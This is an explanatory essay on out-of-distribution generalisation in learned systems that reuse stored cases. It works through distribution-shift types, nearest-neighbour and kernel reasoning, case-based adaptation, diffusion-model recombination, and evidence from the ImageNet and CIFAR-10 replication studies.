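# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned systems that reuse stored experience

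## The argument that reliance on memory makes a system brittle

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a learned system to answer correctly on inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from. This is an old problem in machine learning, and it seems worst for systems that reuse past experience, because that experience can become outdated when the world changes. A common, stronger argument is that such systems must fail as soon as conditions change even slightly.

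In a hypothetical case, a company that sells invoicing software runs a support assistant that draws on 40,000 solved tickets. A customer asks how to save an invoice as a PDF. The assistant finds an old ticket with nearly the same question and sends its answer, which is to open the File menu and choose Export. But an update renamed Export to Share last week, so the customer looks for a command that no longer exists.

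A *case* is a past situation and its answer, here a solved ticket. The assistant's *stored experience* is all the cases it can access. *Retrieval* is finding the tickets most like a new question. The assistant judges likeness with a *similarity measure*, which might count shared words or compare numerical summaries of two texts. *Adaptation* is changing the old answer to fit the new question, here by replacing Export with Share. A *rule* is a learned procedure that gives right answers whether or not similar cases were stored. An assistant with a rule could read the current menu and work out which command produces a PDF, without using any tickets. *Brittleness* is a large loss of accuracy after a change that alters neither the method a task needs nor its difficulty. Renaming a command is such a change, since the customer still opens a menu and clicks once.

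### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for the input (the customer's question) and y for the right answer. The training distribution is the joint probability P(x, y) with which questions and answers occur together in the data the system learned from. The test distribution is the same quantity for the cases it now meets, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. The joint probability splits in two ways:

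P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given a question. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that track what students know, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) both classify distribution shifts by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. This happens to the support assistant when the company starts selling to schools and teachers ask about the same menus in their own vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them, for which the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog".

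In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. During an epidemic, for example, more patients are infected, but infection produces the same symptoms as before. Label shift can do harm because it can change the best prediction for the same input. Suppose that one ticket in ten asks for a refund and the other nine concern invoices, and that the word "charged" appears in 80% of refund tickets and 20% of invoice tickets. A ticket with that word is a refund request with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), about 31%, so the assistant should answer about invoices. If a billing error then raises refunds to half of all tickets, the probability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%, and the assistant should answer about refunds, even though the wording of each kind of ticket hasn't changed.

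In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same question now has a different right answer. (Strict definitions also require P(x) to stay fixed, which separates concept shift from the refund example.) The renamed command is one example. Another is the label "local news", which, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* points out, fits different articles depending on where the newspaper is. The names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, are a third.

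How useful the old cases remain depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, every old answer is still correct, and a developer can retrain the system with each case weighted by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so that cases resembling the new inputs count for more. Dive into Deep Learning explains that this requires only a sample of new inputs, without their answers, but fails for any input that had zero probability in training, because its weight would be infinite. Under label shift, the developer can estimate the new mix of answers from the system's outputs and its known pattern of errors, if the system was fairly accurate to begin with and no new kind of answer has appeared.

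Under concept shift, reweighting cannot help with questions whose answers have changed, because every old case on them has the wrong answer. The textbook's extreme example is a world where the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The pictures stay the same, so nobody can detect the change from them alone. A supervised learner estimates P(y|x) from old data, which is why *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* ranks concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to. Better generalisation does not protect against it, because it extends the old pattern to new questions. An assistant that generalises well will send people to Export even when they phrase the request in words that no ticket contains.

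The menu example is therefore weaker evidence against memory than it first appears. A human agent who knew the software thoroughly but had not read the update notes would also say Export. The possible loss of accuracy is also limited. If each question has one right answer, the mix of questions doesn't change and the rename affects 3% of them, a system that keeps giving the same answers loses at most three percentage points of accuracy, so a larger drop would need another explanation.

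Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on what x includes. If every ticket records the software version, the rename creates a new question, about version 9, that no ticket covers, rather than changing the answer to an old one. The usual definition of concept shift compares the old and new P(y|x) at the same x, so it is ill-defined for inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) instead pairs old inputs with new ones by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible, and measures the shift across those pairs.

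### Where the experience is stored

A system can hold past cases in its trained weights, an external memory, or the current context. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They blend many cases together, so a developer cannot correct just the one ticket that mentions Export. An external memory is a store outside the weights that the system searches while it runs. It keeps each ticket separate, so someone can delete or edit one in a minute. The current context is the text available to the model during one exchange, such as update notes that an employee has pasted in. It is the easiest to change, but the model loses it when the exchange ends unless something saves it.

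Many systems combine external memory, context and weights. Retrieval copies a ticket from the external memory into the context, and a model reads it using abilities stored in its weights. A wrong answer may then come from an outdated ticket, from a learned pattern in the weights that overrides a correct ticket, or from a search that returned the wrong ticket. Each of these faults needs a different fix.

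Storing experience in weights also makes generalisation hard to measure. Training data may contain test items or close copies of them, which is called *contamination*. A system can then pass the test by *memorisation*, which means getting a case right only because that case was in the training data. A high score on a contaminated test may be weak evidence of how the system will perform on new cases. A drop in the score after someone rewords the items is also hard to interpret, because the original score may have been inflated.

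### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument from memory to brittleness has four premises. Each one makes a claim that evidence could overturn.

1. The system answers a new input by reapplying similar stored cases. This is false if deleting those cases, from the store or from the training data, leaves its answers as good as before.
2. Reapplying a case works only for inputs close to it. This is false if accuracy holds level as inputs move further from the nearest stored case, on a measure of distance that the experimenter chose beforehand.
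3. Small changes carry an input away from the cases that would answer it rightly, or towards cases that answer it wrongly. This is false if the system's similarity measure still ranks the right cases first after such changes.
4. When the retrieved case does not fit, the system has neither a rule nor adaptation to fall back on. This is false if the system regularly gives right answers where copying the nearest case would give wrong ones.

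The conclusion is that the system fails under small shifts.

The renamed command does not illustrate premise 3, because the right answer changed while the customer's question stayed the same. It would illustrate the premise if the customer noticed the new command and asked how to "share" an invoice as a PDF, and that wording led the assistant to retrieve tickets about giving a colleague access to an account and explain permissions. Whether the customer gets a useful reply then depends on premise 4. An assistant with the update notes in its context might disregard the irrelevant tickets and answer correctly.

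The word "must" in the conclusion requires strong premises. One striking failure shows only that some small change harms some system. The argument shows that memory-based systems generally fail under small shifts only if premise 3 holds for most small changes and premise 4 holds for most tasks on which people use these systems. A single model could also satisfy all four premises in arithmetic and none in translation.

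### Chollet's version and Marcus's version

The best-known statement of this argument comes from François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC Prize's post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), he describes a large language model as a repository of "vector programs", millions of small procedures learned from human writing. A prompt points to one of them, and the model fetches it and runs it on the text at hand, a process he calls "memorize, fetch, apply". In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook Deep Learning with Python, he gives the example of a request to explain list-sorting in the style of a pirate, which retrieves knowledge about sorting and then a procedure for changing the style.

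This claim is looser than premise 1. A support ticket holds a finished answer, whereas a stored procedure can handle inputs that no training case contained, which makes it somewhat like a rule. Chollet does not count it as one because such procedures often work for some values and fail for others. He argues that a model that has seen many sums estimates the next one by interpolating between them and never learns the exact method of carrying digits.

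Chollet's post is also mostly about novelty rather than small changes. He grants that "memorize, fetch, apply" can reach any level of skill at any task, given the right training data. But he argues that it can't handle a task unlike those in the data, because the model can't recombine its procedures into a new one on the spot. This is premise 4 applied to tasks far from the stored cases. He exempts o3, the model he is writing about, because he infers that it searches through possible chains of reasoning while it works on a problem, and he concludes that this fixes the defect. His evidence was scores on the foundation's puzzles, and these scores have kept changing. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% on a later, different version of the test in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

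The claim about small shifts comes from *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog, where Chollet wrote that a network's outputs quickly stop making sense if new inputs "differ even slightly" from the training data. The textbook chapter is milder in one place, where it says that networks can handle inputs that "deviate a bit" from what they know, but elsewhere it says that language models fail on "tiny variations" of familiar patterns. For example, an early version of ChatGPT treated ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers as equal in weight because the web is full of the trick question with one kilo of each.

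These statements can be reconciled only if the size of a change is not treated as a single quantity. Chollet's networks cope with the kinds of change that the training data covered densely, such as a new camera angle on a cat. The steel question differs from a famous one by a single number, but that number changes the answer. A smooth curve fitted to past data tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which helps with the cat but can produce the wrong answer about the steel. Chollet's other favourite example shows the opposite failure. An adversarial image has been altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a classifier, and the classifier changes its output from "panda" to "gibbon" when the output should have stayed the same. His cases of brittleness therefore include models that respond too little to a change and models that respond too much, and reliance on stored cases probably does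 not explain both.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, makes an older version of the argument. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), he calls it the "training distribution argument" and dates it to 1998. It holds that neural networks generalise within the distribution of data they were trained on, but that their generalisations "tend to break down outside that distribution". This is a hedged form of premise 2, and it leaves open how far outside the distribution an input has to be. Marcus also told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that approximating a function is different from learning it, which is close to premise 4. His example is a small network that learns to repeat its input from even numbers in binary and is then given odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last digit never varied in training. A person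 would call the change trivial, but odd numbers had probability zero in the training distribution, and reweighting old cases breaks down under that condition.

Marcus also raises a difficulty with inferring a missing rule from a failed test. Many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when it has eight discs. People who know the method can still slip in carrying it out, so an error alone does not show that they lack the method. He replies that human errors often come from limited memory, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory should not fail for that reason. That is a fair expectation, but it does not settle whether a given error came from a missing rule or from a slip in a long calculation.

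### The view that memorising and generalising go together

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the argument's premise that memorisation and generalisation are opposed. His *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* starts from the classical theory, in which a model that can memorise arbitrary data is not guaranteed to do well on new data. In practice, networks that can fit even random labels generalise well when the labels are real, contrary to a simple reading of that theory. Lampinen holds that a network can learn the common pattern and also memorise the exceptions, and that memorising sometimes helps. For example, a model that stores the penguin as an exception need not distort what it has learned about birds in general to fit it.

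Lampinen accepts that language models give the stock answer to a brainteaser that someone has altered, and he calls this a clear instance of overfitting. He suggests, though, that the problem may be confined to questions that sound like the famous one, and that elsewhere the model relies on what it learned in general. Marcus's account predicts that errors should increase as inputs move away from the training data, whereas Lampinen's implies that many errors should cluster close to heavily memorised items and become less common further away.

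*Latent learning* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Lampinen as corresponding author, concedes more to the critics. It suggests that AI systems mostly apply what they have learned only when the current task explicitly cues it, or when they can generalise to it from similar material or processes. As a remedy, it proposes another kind of memory, a store of past episodes that the system can consult alongside its weights. A full record keeps details that learning for one task throws away but a later task may need. In the support example, a model that had reduced its tickets to "PDF: File, Export" would have nothing else to offer after the update, while a complete old ticket might also mention a keyboard shortcut that still works.

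## How a stored case is found and reused

The first two premises are that a system reapplies similar stored cases and that this works only for inputs close to those cases. They are easiest to test on the nearest-neighbour method, which keeps every case in full, finds the one closest to a new input and returns its answer.

### Copying the nearest case

Suppose the right answer is always y = 2x and the store holds five correct cases, at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Queries at x = 5.4 and x = 8 both retrieve the nearest case, at x = 5, and get its answer, 10. The right answers are 10.8 and 16.

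There is a limit to how wrong a copied answer can be. Let g(x) be the true answer and let L be the fastest rate at which it can change, so that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for any two inputs. If the nearest case is x_i and its stored answer is correct, the system returns g(x_i), and so

error = |g(x_i) − g(x)| ≤ L|x_i − x|

The error is at most L times the distance to the nearest case. In the example, L is 2 and the distances are 0.4 and 3, so the limits are 0.8 and 6, and both errors equal their limits.

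This supports only a mild form of premise 2. The guarantee weakens steadily with distance from a stored case, but a small step weakens it only slightly unless L is large, as it is for trick questions such as the one about steel and feathers.

When the answers are categories, accuracy can stay the same as the stored neighbours get further from the new case, up to a point. Suppose a new ticket has a 0.9 probability of being a refund request, and this probability changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. A system that averages the labels of many neighbours, all less than four units away, will estimate a probability above 0.5, apart from sampling noise. It will therefore make the same decision as it would with neighbours right beside the ticket.

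Kernel regression uses all the cases at once. Its prediction is

f(x) = Σ w_i K(x, x_i)

where the kernel K is a similarity measure and w_i is a weight that fitting assigns to case i. Much depends on the kernel. A popular choice is the Gaussian, K(x, x_i) = exp(−(x − x_i)²/2), which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. With this kernel the system can reproduce all five stored answers exactly, but at x = 8 it returns about 0.1, because even the nearest case has a similarity of only 0.01. Now let the kernel be the product x·x_i. The weights w_i = y_i/55 fit the same five cases (55 is the sum of the squares of 1 to 5), and the prediction works out at exactly 2x for every x, including 16 at x = 8.

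The Gaussian and the product kernel both give weighted sums over the same five cases, so the form of the sum does not determine how far a system can generalise. Deleting a case is a better test. Without the case at x = 5, the nearest-neighbour answer to the query at 5.4 drops from 10 to 8, as premise 1 implies. The product kernel, refitted to the four remaining cases, still gives 2x everywhere, so it has a rule. (A later section applies this idea to arithmetic with a hold-out test.) The product kernel succeeds because it assumes that answers are proportional to inputs. If the true relation were y = x², it could not reproduce even the stored answers.

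### Adapting the answer

Case-based reasoning adapts stored answers to new problems, whereas nearest-neighbour prediction only copies them. This branch of AI grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale in the early 1980s, and Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it in 1994 as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In the invoicing example, the assistant retrieves the old ticket about PDFs and reuses its answer with Export changed to Share. It tests the new answer against the current menu, revises it if the command isn't there, and retains the corrected ticket as a new case. Agents that look up past episodes while they run follow a similar cycle.

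Adaptation removes the large error in the numerical example. The query at x = 8 is 8/5 times the retrieved input, so the system multiplies the retrieved answer by 8/5 and gets 16. This works because y is proportional to x. If the true relation were y = 2x + 3, the stored answer at 5 would be 13 and scaling would give 20.8 instead of 19, which is still much closer than copying 13. But if the right answer were 10 for every input, scaling would introduce an error of 6 that copying avoids.

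A programmer can write such an adaptation by hand, or the system may be able to derive it from the stored cases. Neighbouring cases in the example differ by 1 in x and by 2 in y, so the system can add three steps of 2 to the retrieved answer. That gives 10 + 6 = 16 for y = 2x, and 13 + 6 = 19 for y = 2x + 3. Such a system uses only stored cases, yet it answers correctly far from all of them as long as the trend continues, so premise 4 is false of it on this task.

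The last two steps of the cycle affect later queries. Once the system has retained a correct case at x = 8, a query at 8.3 lies 0.3 from its nearest case instead of 3.3, and the limit on a copied answer's error falls from 6.6 to 0.6. But if the system had skipped the revision and retained the copied answer of 10 at x = 8, the answer copied for every nearby query would also be off by about 6.

### Choosing what counts as similar

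The error bound uses distance in x, the feature that determines the answer, but a real system often has other features too. Suppose each case also carries a serial number. The case at x = 1 has the number 2,010, the case at x = 5 has 9,000, and the other three have numbers between 6,000 and 7,000. A query arrives at x = 5.4 with the number 2,000. In straight-line distance over both features, the case at x = 5 is about 7,000 units away and the case at x = 1 is about 11, so the system returns the latter's answer, 2, instead of the correct 10.8.

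If the same query had carried the serial number 8,990, the system would have retrieved the case at 5 and answered 10. The serial number has no bearing on the correct answer, yet changing it raised the error from 0.8 to 8.8. This illustrates premise 3, which makes the system brittle. Dividing every serial number by 10,000 when computing distances fixes the problem without changing the store. The case at 5 is then about 0.8 units from the query and the case at 1 about 4.4, so the system retrieves the case at 5 again.

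### Old cases and new inputs

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, analyse how much old cases help under covariate shift. They assume that P(y|x) varies smoothly with the input, which generalises the assumption behind the error bound. They also assume a limit on how often P(y|x) is close to one half, where classification is hardest.

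The transfer exponent, γ, measures the shift between old and new data. It compares how much of each falls within a small radius of a typical new input, and it is larger if the old data thin out faster than the new as the radius shrinks. If the old data cover every region at least in some fixed proportion to the new, γ is 0. If some new inputs lie where there are no old data, γ is infinite and old cases give almost no help. An intermediate case is when the old inputs fill a cube evenly and the new ones lie on a flat plane through it, which makes γ equal to 1. Reweighting old cases fails here because the plane had probability zero in the old distribution, but a new input on the plane still has old neighbours close by on either side.

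The k-nearest-neighbour method takes a vote among the k closest cases. Kpotufe and Martinet's main result is a proof that, with a suitable k, its error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks as fast as that of the best possible method under the same assumptions, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the other method knows both input distributions exactly. A large γ can still make old cases far less useful than new ones. If the new inputs in a smooth problem vary in two dimensions and the old ones were spread over six, γ is 4, and by their formula a million old cases help roughly as much as a thousand new ones.

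Under these assumptions, a nearest-neighbour system does worse on shifted inputs because the old data contain too little information about them, and replacing the system with another kind of learner would not help much. A learner can do better only by assuming more about the answers, as the product kernel does. But the result is about worst cases and growing datasets, and doesn't predict how a particular system will do on a particular shift.

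### People as collections of cases

Psychologists have studied the same kind of system as a model of human memory. In exemplar models, people store individual examples of a category and never compute a separate summary. Robert Nosofsky's 1986 version classifies a new object by adding up its similarity to all stored members of each category and comparing the totals. Each feature has an attention weight in the similarity measure, and the right weights would have fixed the serial-number problem. The weights change with the task. When only size matters, for example, a high weight on size and a low weight on angle make differences in size count more and differences in angle count less.

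People who have studied distorted versions of a pattern often recognise the undistorted original, the prototype, although they have never seen it. These models seem unable to explain this, but Douglas Hintzman's MINERVA 2, also from 1986, shows how a store of examples alone can produce it. Each memory is a list of features with values such as +1 and −1. A new item activates every memory at once. The similarity between the item and a memory is the number of matching features minus the number of mismatches, divided by the number of features compared. The memory's activation is the cube of that similarity, and the sum of all the activations measures how familiar the item is.

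For example, suppose the prototype has ten features, all +1, and the store holds five distortions of it. The first has features 1 and 2 flipped to −1, the second has 3 and 4 flipped, and so on. The prototype matches each distortion on eight features and differs on two, so each similarity is 0.6, each activation is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the total is 1.08. A stored distortion activates its own memory fully, at 1, but it differs from each of the others on four features, and those add only 0.2³ = 0.008 apiece, for a total of 1.03. The prototype therefore seems slightly more familiar than an item in the store. An unseen pattern with features 1 and 3 flipped, which is just as distorted as the stored ones, reaches only 0.46.

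MINERVA 2 also returns content, which it computes by adding up the stored memories, each multiplied by its activation. Every feature of the prototype is +1 in four of the memories and −1 in one, so when the item is the prototype, every sum is positive and the system reconstructs the prototype exactly. When the item is a stored distortion, its own memory outweighs the others, and its two flipped features come back flipped. The same store can therefore produce either the general pattern or an individual exception, depending on the item.

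Deleting the memory of a stored distortion lowers the distortion's value from 1.03 to 0.03, but the prototype's only from 1.08 to 0.86. A system that stores only cases can therefore respond correctly to a pattern that no case contains, and can still do so after losing any one case. This is a weaker kind of abstraction than a rule, since the prototype lies in the middle of the stored examples and the calculation gives no reason to expect success far outside them.

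### Are trained networks kernel machines?

A neural network doesn't keep its training cases in a list. However, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) offers a proof that trained networks are approximately kernel machines, which he describes as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction".

The proof follows the effect of each training step. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on the training cases. A step that corrects the output for case x_i also shifts the output for a different input x, and the shift is larger if the two outputs depend on the weights in the same way. The gradient ∇_w y(x) lists how much the output at x would change with each weight, so the dot product of the gradients at x and x_i measures this dependence. Adding up every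 shift over the course of training gives

y(x) = b + Σ a_i K(x, x_i), with K(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇_w y(x) · ∇_w y(x_i) dt

Here b is the network's output before training, a_i reflects how strongly errors on case i drove the changes, and the integral runs along the path the weights took. The formula becomes exact as the training steps shrink toward zero. Domingos suggests that it helps explain why networks can get worse quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training case, because kernel methods do the same in spaces with many dimensions.

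Later papers address the differences between this formula and real training. Domingos notes that a_i and b depend on the query here, whereas they are constants in an ordinary kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, point out that the result is therefore an ensemble of kernel machines, with no single kernel to analyse. They also measure substantial errors in the formula at step sizes used in practice, and derive an exact version for classifiers trained with the standard loss, provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to training on random batches and to common optimisers such as Adam. Their version describes the network's average output over the random choices in training,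 with a remainder that shrinks with the step size.

The mathematics is reasonably sound, but it does not show that networks are brittle. One reason is that the path kernel compares gradients rather than measuring the distance between inputs. Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart and still be close in terms of gradients. A query may therefore be far from every training input and still be very similar to many of them under the path kernel.

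A more basic problem is that the theorem covers models that generalise well as well as those that generalise badly. It applies to the model y = ax, which learns a = 2 from the five cases by gradient descent and is then right at every x. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) find that the formula holds exactly for linear regression, with the product of the inputs as its kernel, the same kernel that gave 16 at x = 8. If the theorem is true of this model and also of a network that fails on the slightest change, it can't explain why the network fails.

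Courtois and colleagues also found both outcomes in networks. One task was to decide whether the middle of a row of 64 positions lay between two marked points. A network trained on 1,024 examples by plain gradient descent, the setting of Domingos's theorem, answered correctly for all 2,016 possible inputs. Comparing raw inputs would not have been enough, because two rows equally far from a given row can need different answers.

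In a harder version, the network had to fill in every stretch between boundary points in a row of 128 positions, which a simple left-to-right count can do. After training on rows with 10 boundary points, a network designed for this task had an error of about 0.0000001 on rows with 20. Small changes to the design made the results worse. With one filter enlarged, training no longer reached the correct solution. With extra layers instead, the error was about 0.001 on rows with 10 points and about 0.01 on rows with 20.

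They also trained a U-Net, a standard image network, to fill in two-dimensional outlines. Its output overlapped 99.8% with the correct shapes, and it handled some difficult outlines it had not seen, but on a more convoluted outline the overlap dropped to 51%. The same simple count also works on that outline, so the network had evidently learned something else.

Courtois and colleagues' results suggest that gradient descent sometimes finds the general procedure and sometimes doesn't, and that the kernel formula describes the network in both cases. This narrower conclusion fits the results better than their own, which is that Domingos is right and networks only interpolate between known examples. Examining the kernel of a particular network could distinguish the two cases. Guo and colleagues take this approach when they link the error that remains after training to the parts of the target that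 the network's kernel cannot represent.

### Reusing parts of cases

All these systems compare whole cases. Much changes when the unit of reuse is smaller, as it is in image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. At each step it uses a score function, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the image more probable.

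In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) write down the score function that perfectly fits the training objective for a finite training set. This function pulls the noisy image towards every training image, with more weight on those the noisy image more probably came from. As the noisy image moves closer to one of them, that one gains weight, until the process ends in an exact copy. A model that achieved its objective perfectly could therefore produce only its training images, but real diffusion models plainly produce new ones.

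Their explanation rests on two limits of convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters. One is locality, where the update to a pixel depends only on a small patch around it. The other is equivariance, where the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears in the image. Equivariance alone would only allow shifted copies of training images. With locality as well, each patch is pulled towards a matching patch in the training set, and distant patches can follow different images, which produces a mosaic of stored patches. If an image had 16 regions and each could follow any of 1,000 training images, there would be up to 10⁴⁸ combinations, although most are ruled out because neighbouring patches must agree.

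Kamb and Ganguli tested this by computing the mosaics directly and comparing them, image by image, with what trained networks produced from the same noise. After they had tuned the patch size at each stage, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image collections, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs, because late in the process the patches are too small for one part of a body to affect another.

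Such an image can be far from every stored image even though each of its patches is close to a stored patch. Premise 2 therefore looks false for whole images but may still be true for patches. The extra limbs show that recombination fails on facts about the whole image that no patch contains.

The evidence is strongest for purely convolutional networks. For models that also have self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another, the median r² fell to about 0.77 on one of the collections. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) disputes that locality is the general explanation. In its experiments, models trained on the same images sometimes produced copies and sometimes didn't, and it concludes that novelty depends on how well the network's design suits the data. The reusable parts can also be something other than patches. *Local Mechanisms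 of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) extends the idea of a local score to any case where each part of an image depends on only a few other parts or conditions, and proves that a certain class of compositional data has this structure.

The amount of data also matters. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on sets of increasing size and found that small sets led to copies and large ones to new images. Around the transition, the models also repeatedly generated a few spurious patterns that were absent from the training data. In an example using points on a circle, a model trained on two points reproduced those two. With nine, it also settled on points that were not in the data, and with 1,000 it learned something close to the whole circle. Deleting one point would greatly change the model trained on two but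 hardly change the model trained on 1,000, so the truth of premise 1 can depend on how many cases a network has seen.

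## How to tell whether a shift is small

To test premise 3, that small changes lead a system to the wrong stored cases, an experimenter needs a way to measure the size of a change. One way is to compare the raw inputs, for example by summing the pixel-by-pixel differences between two images. Another is to compare the system's representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each input on the way to its answer. A third is to ask people how different the inputs look, or whether the second one is harder.

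### Three measures that disagree

A shift can be large in raw pixel distance but look small to a person. Moving a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, one pixel to the side changes every pixel by the largest possible amount, but a person sees the same stripes. Mirroring a photograph changes most of its pixels but none of its contents. Models often cope well with such changes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and found that mirroring an image or moving it sideways lowered accuracy only slightly.

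The same tests suggest that a system's representation can differ from human judgement. Accuracy fell most when the image's scale changed. A person still recognises a chimpanzee that fills less of the frame, at least until it becomes tiny. A network computes its answer from its representation, so when a right answer becomes wrong, the representation must have crossed a boundary between two categories.

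The same raw distance can also correspond to a larger change in one network's representation than in another's. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that random noise harmed CLIP models more than similar models trained on labelled images, and traced the difference mainly to preprocessing. Both kinds of model subtract a constant from each pixel value and divide by another before the network receives the image, but their constants differ. Dividing by 0.25 instead of 0.5, for example, doubles both the noise that enters the network and the contrast of the picture. CLIP models became more robust when the researchers gave them the other models' constants.

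Premise 3 links two of these measures. Under this premise, changes that are small to a person, in that they affect neither the method nor the difficulty, are large in the system's own measure of similarity. Raw distance is not enough to test either half of the premise. For example, changing one number in a word problem leaves the text nearly identical, but may or may not make the problem harder.

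Distance in the representation is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) examined 50 instances of a classifier for radar images and measured the share of test images that lay close to training images in each instance's representation. This share had a statistically significant relation to accuracy on only one data set, and the correlations there were weak, between 0.30 and 0.36.

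Human judgement has the advantage of measuring difficulty directly. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades distorted images on a human-centred scale that runs from a reference level through near-OOD to far-OOD. Models typically beat people at the reference level, and both groups got worse as the distortion increased. At the near-OOD level, people's errors overlapped more with other people's errors than with models' errors. A model can therefore match human accuracy under a shift and still get different images wrong.

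### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was the main test of image classifiers for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make the shift as small as possible. They built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same instructions for selecting correct examples. They then used it to test existing models from a decade of research.

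Every model lost accuracy, usually between 11 and 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten categories, models lost between 3 and 15 points.

Chance cannot explain losses of this size, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. The results also count against overfitting to the old test, even though researchers had spent years tuning models against it. If the models had overfitted, later gains on the old test should have carried over less to the new one. But the models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images probably differed systematically from the old ones, despite their efforts to avoid this.

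Recht and colleagues found that the losses in accuracy depended heavily on the last step in building a test set, choosing images from the pool of candidates. At least ten workers saw each candidate, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it as an example of the category. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels.

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
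|---|---|---|
| The ten most often selected images in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Same spread of frequencies as in the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |

The large losses come from the last rule, which looks the fairest because it matches the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this matching was flawed, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people in general who would select an image, and the same estimate implies different true shares for images from different sources.

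Suppose that every image is either clear, so that 90% of workers would select it, or doubtful, so that 50% would. Someone has already filtered the original test images, so nine in ten of them are clear, compared with only half of the new candidates. Take one image from each source that seven of ten workers selected. By Bayes' rule, the original image is clear with probability 0.82 and the new one with probability 0.33. Their expected true selection frequencies are therefore about 0.83 and 0.63, although the two images look matched. A new test set built by matching images this way will be harder than the original.

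Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image and found averages of 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the rebuilt one. After they corrected for this mismatch, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. About two thirds of the drop came from images that people also find less clear. That part doesn't count as brittleness, which requires that the change leave the difficulty unchanged.

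The CIFAR-10 result is harder to dismiss because Recht and colleagues tested people on the original and new images that the models found most difficult, and human accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets.

### Accuracy on the line

The size of a drop in percentage points is also a poor way to compare models. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest 12.5, so the weak one looks four times as brittle. But Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which a single cause could produce both losses. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier j has a skill s_j, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s_j − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

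accuracy of classifier j = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising the mean difficulty without changing the variance lowers the probit of accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), by the same amount for every classifier. Subtracting 0.45 from the probit turns 98.4% into 95.5% and 85.6% into 73.0%. The measured values were 95.5% and 73.1%, so a uniform rise in difficulty fits both the best and the worst model.

This regularity also holds beyond rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data, with both on the probit scale. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.99 or above on several variants of CIFAR-10 and 0.98 for satellite images from later years than the training data. Changing a model's design, training time or number of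 training images moved it along the line but not off it.

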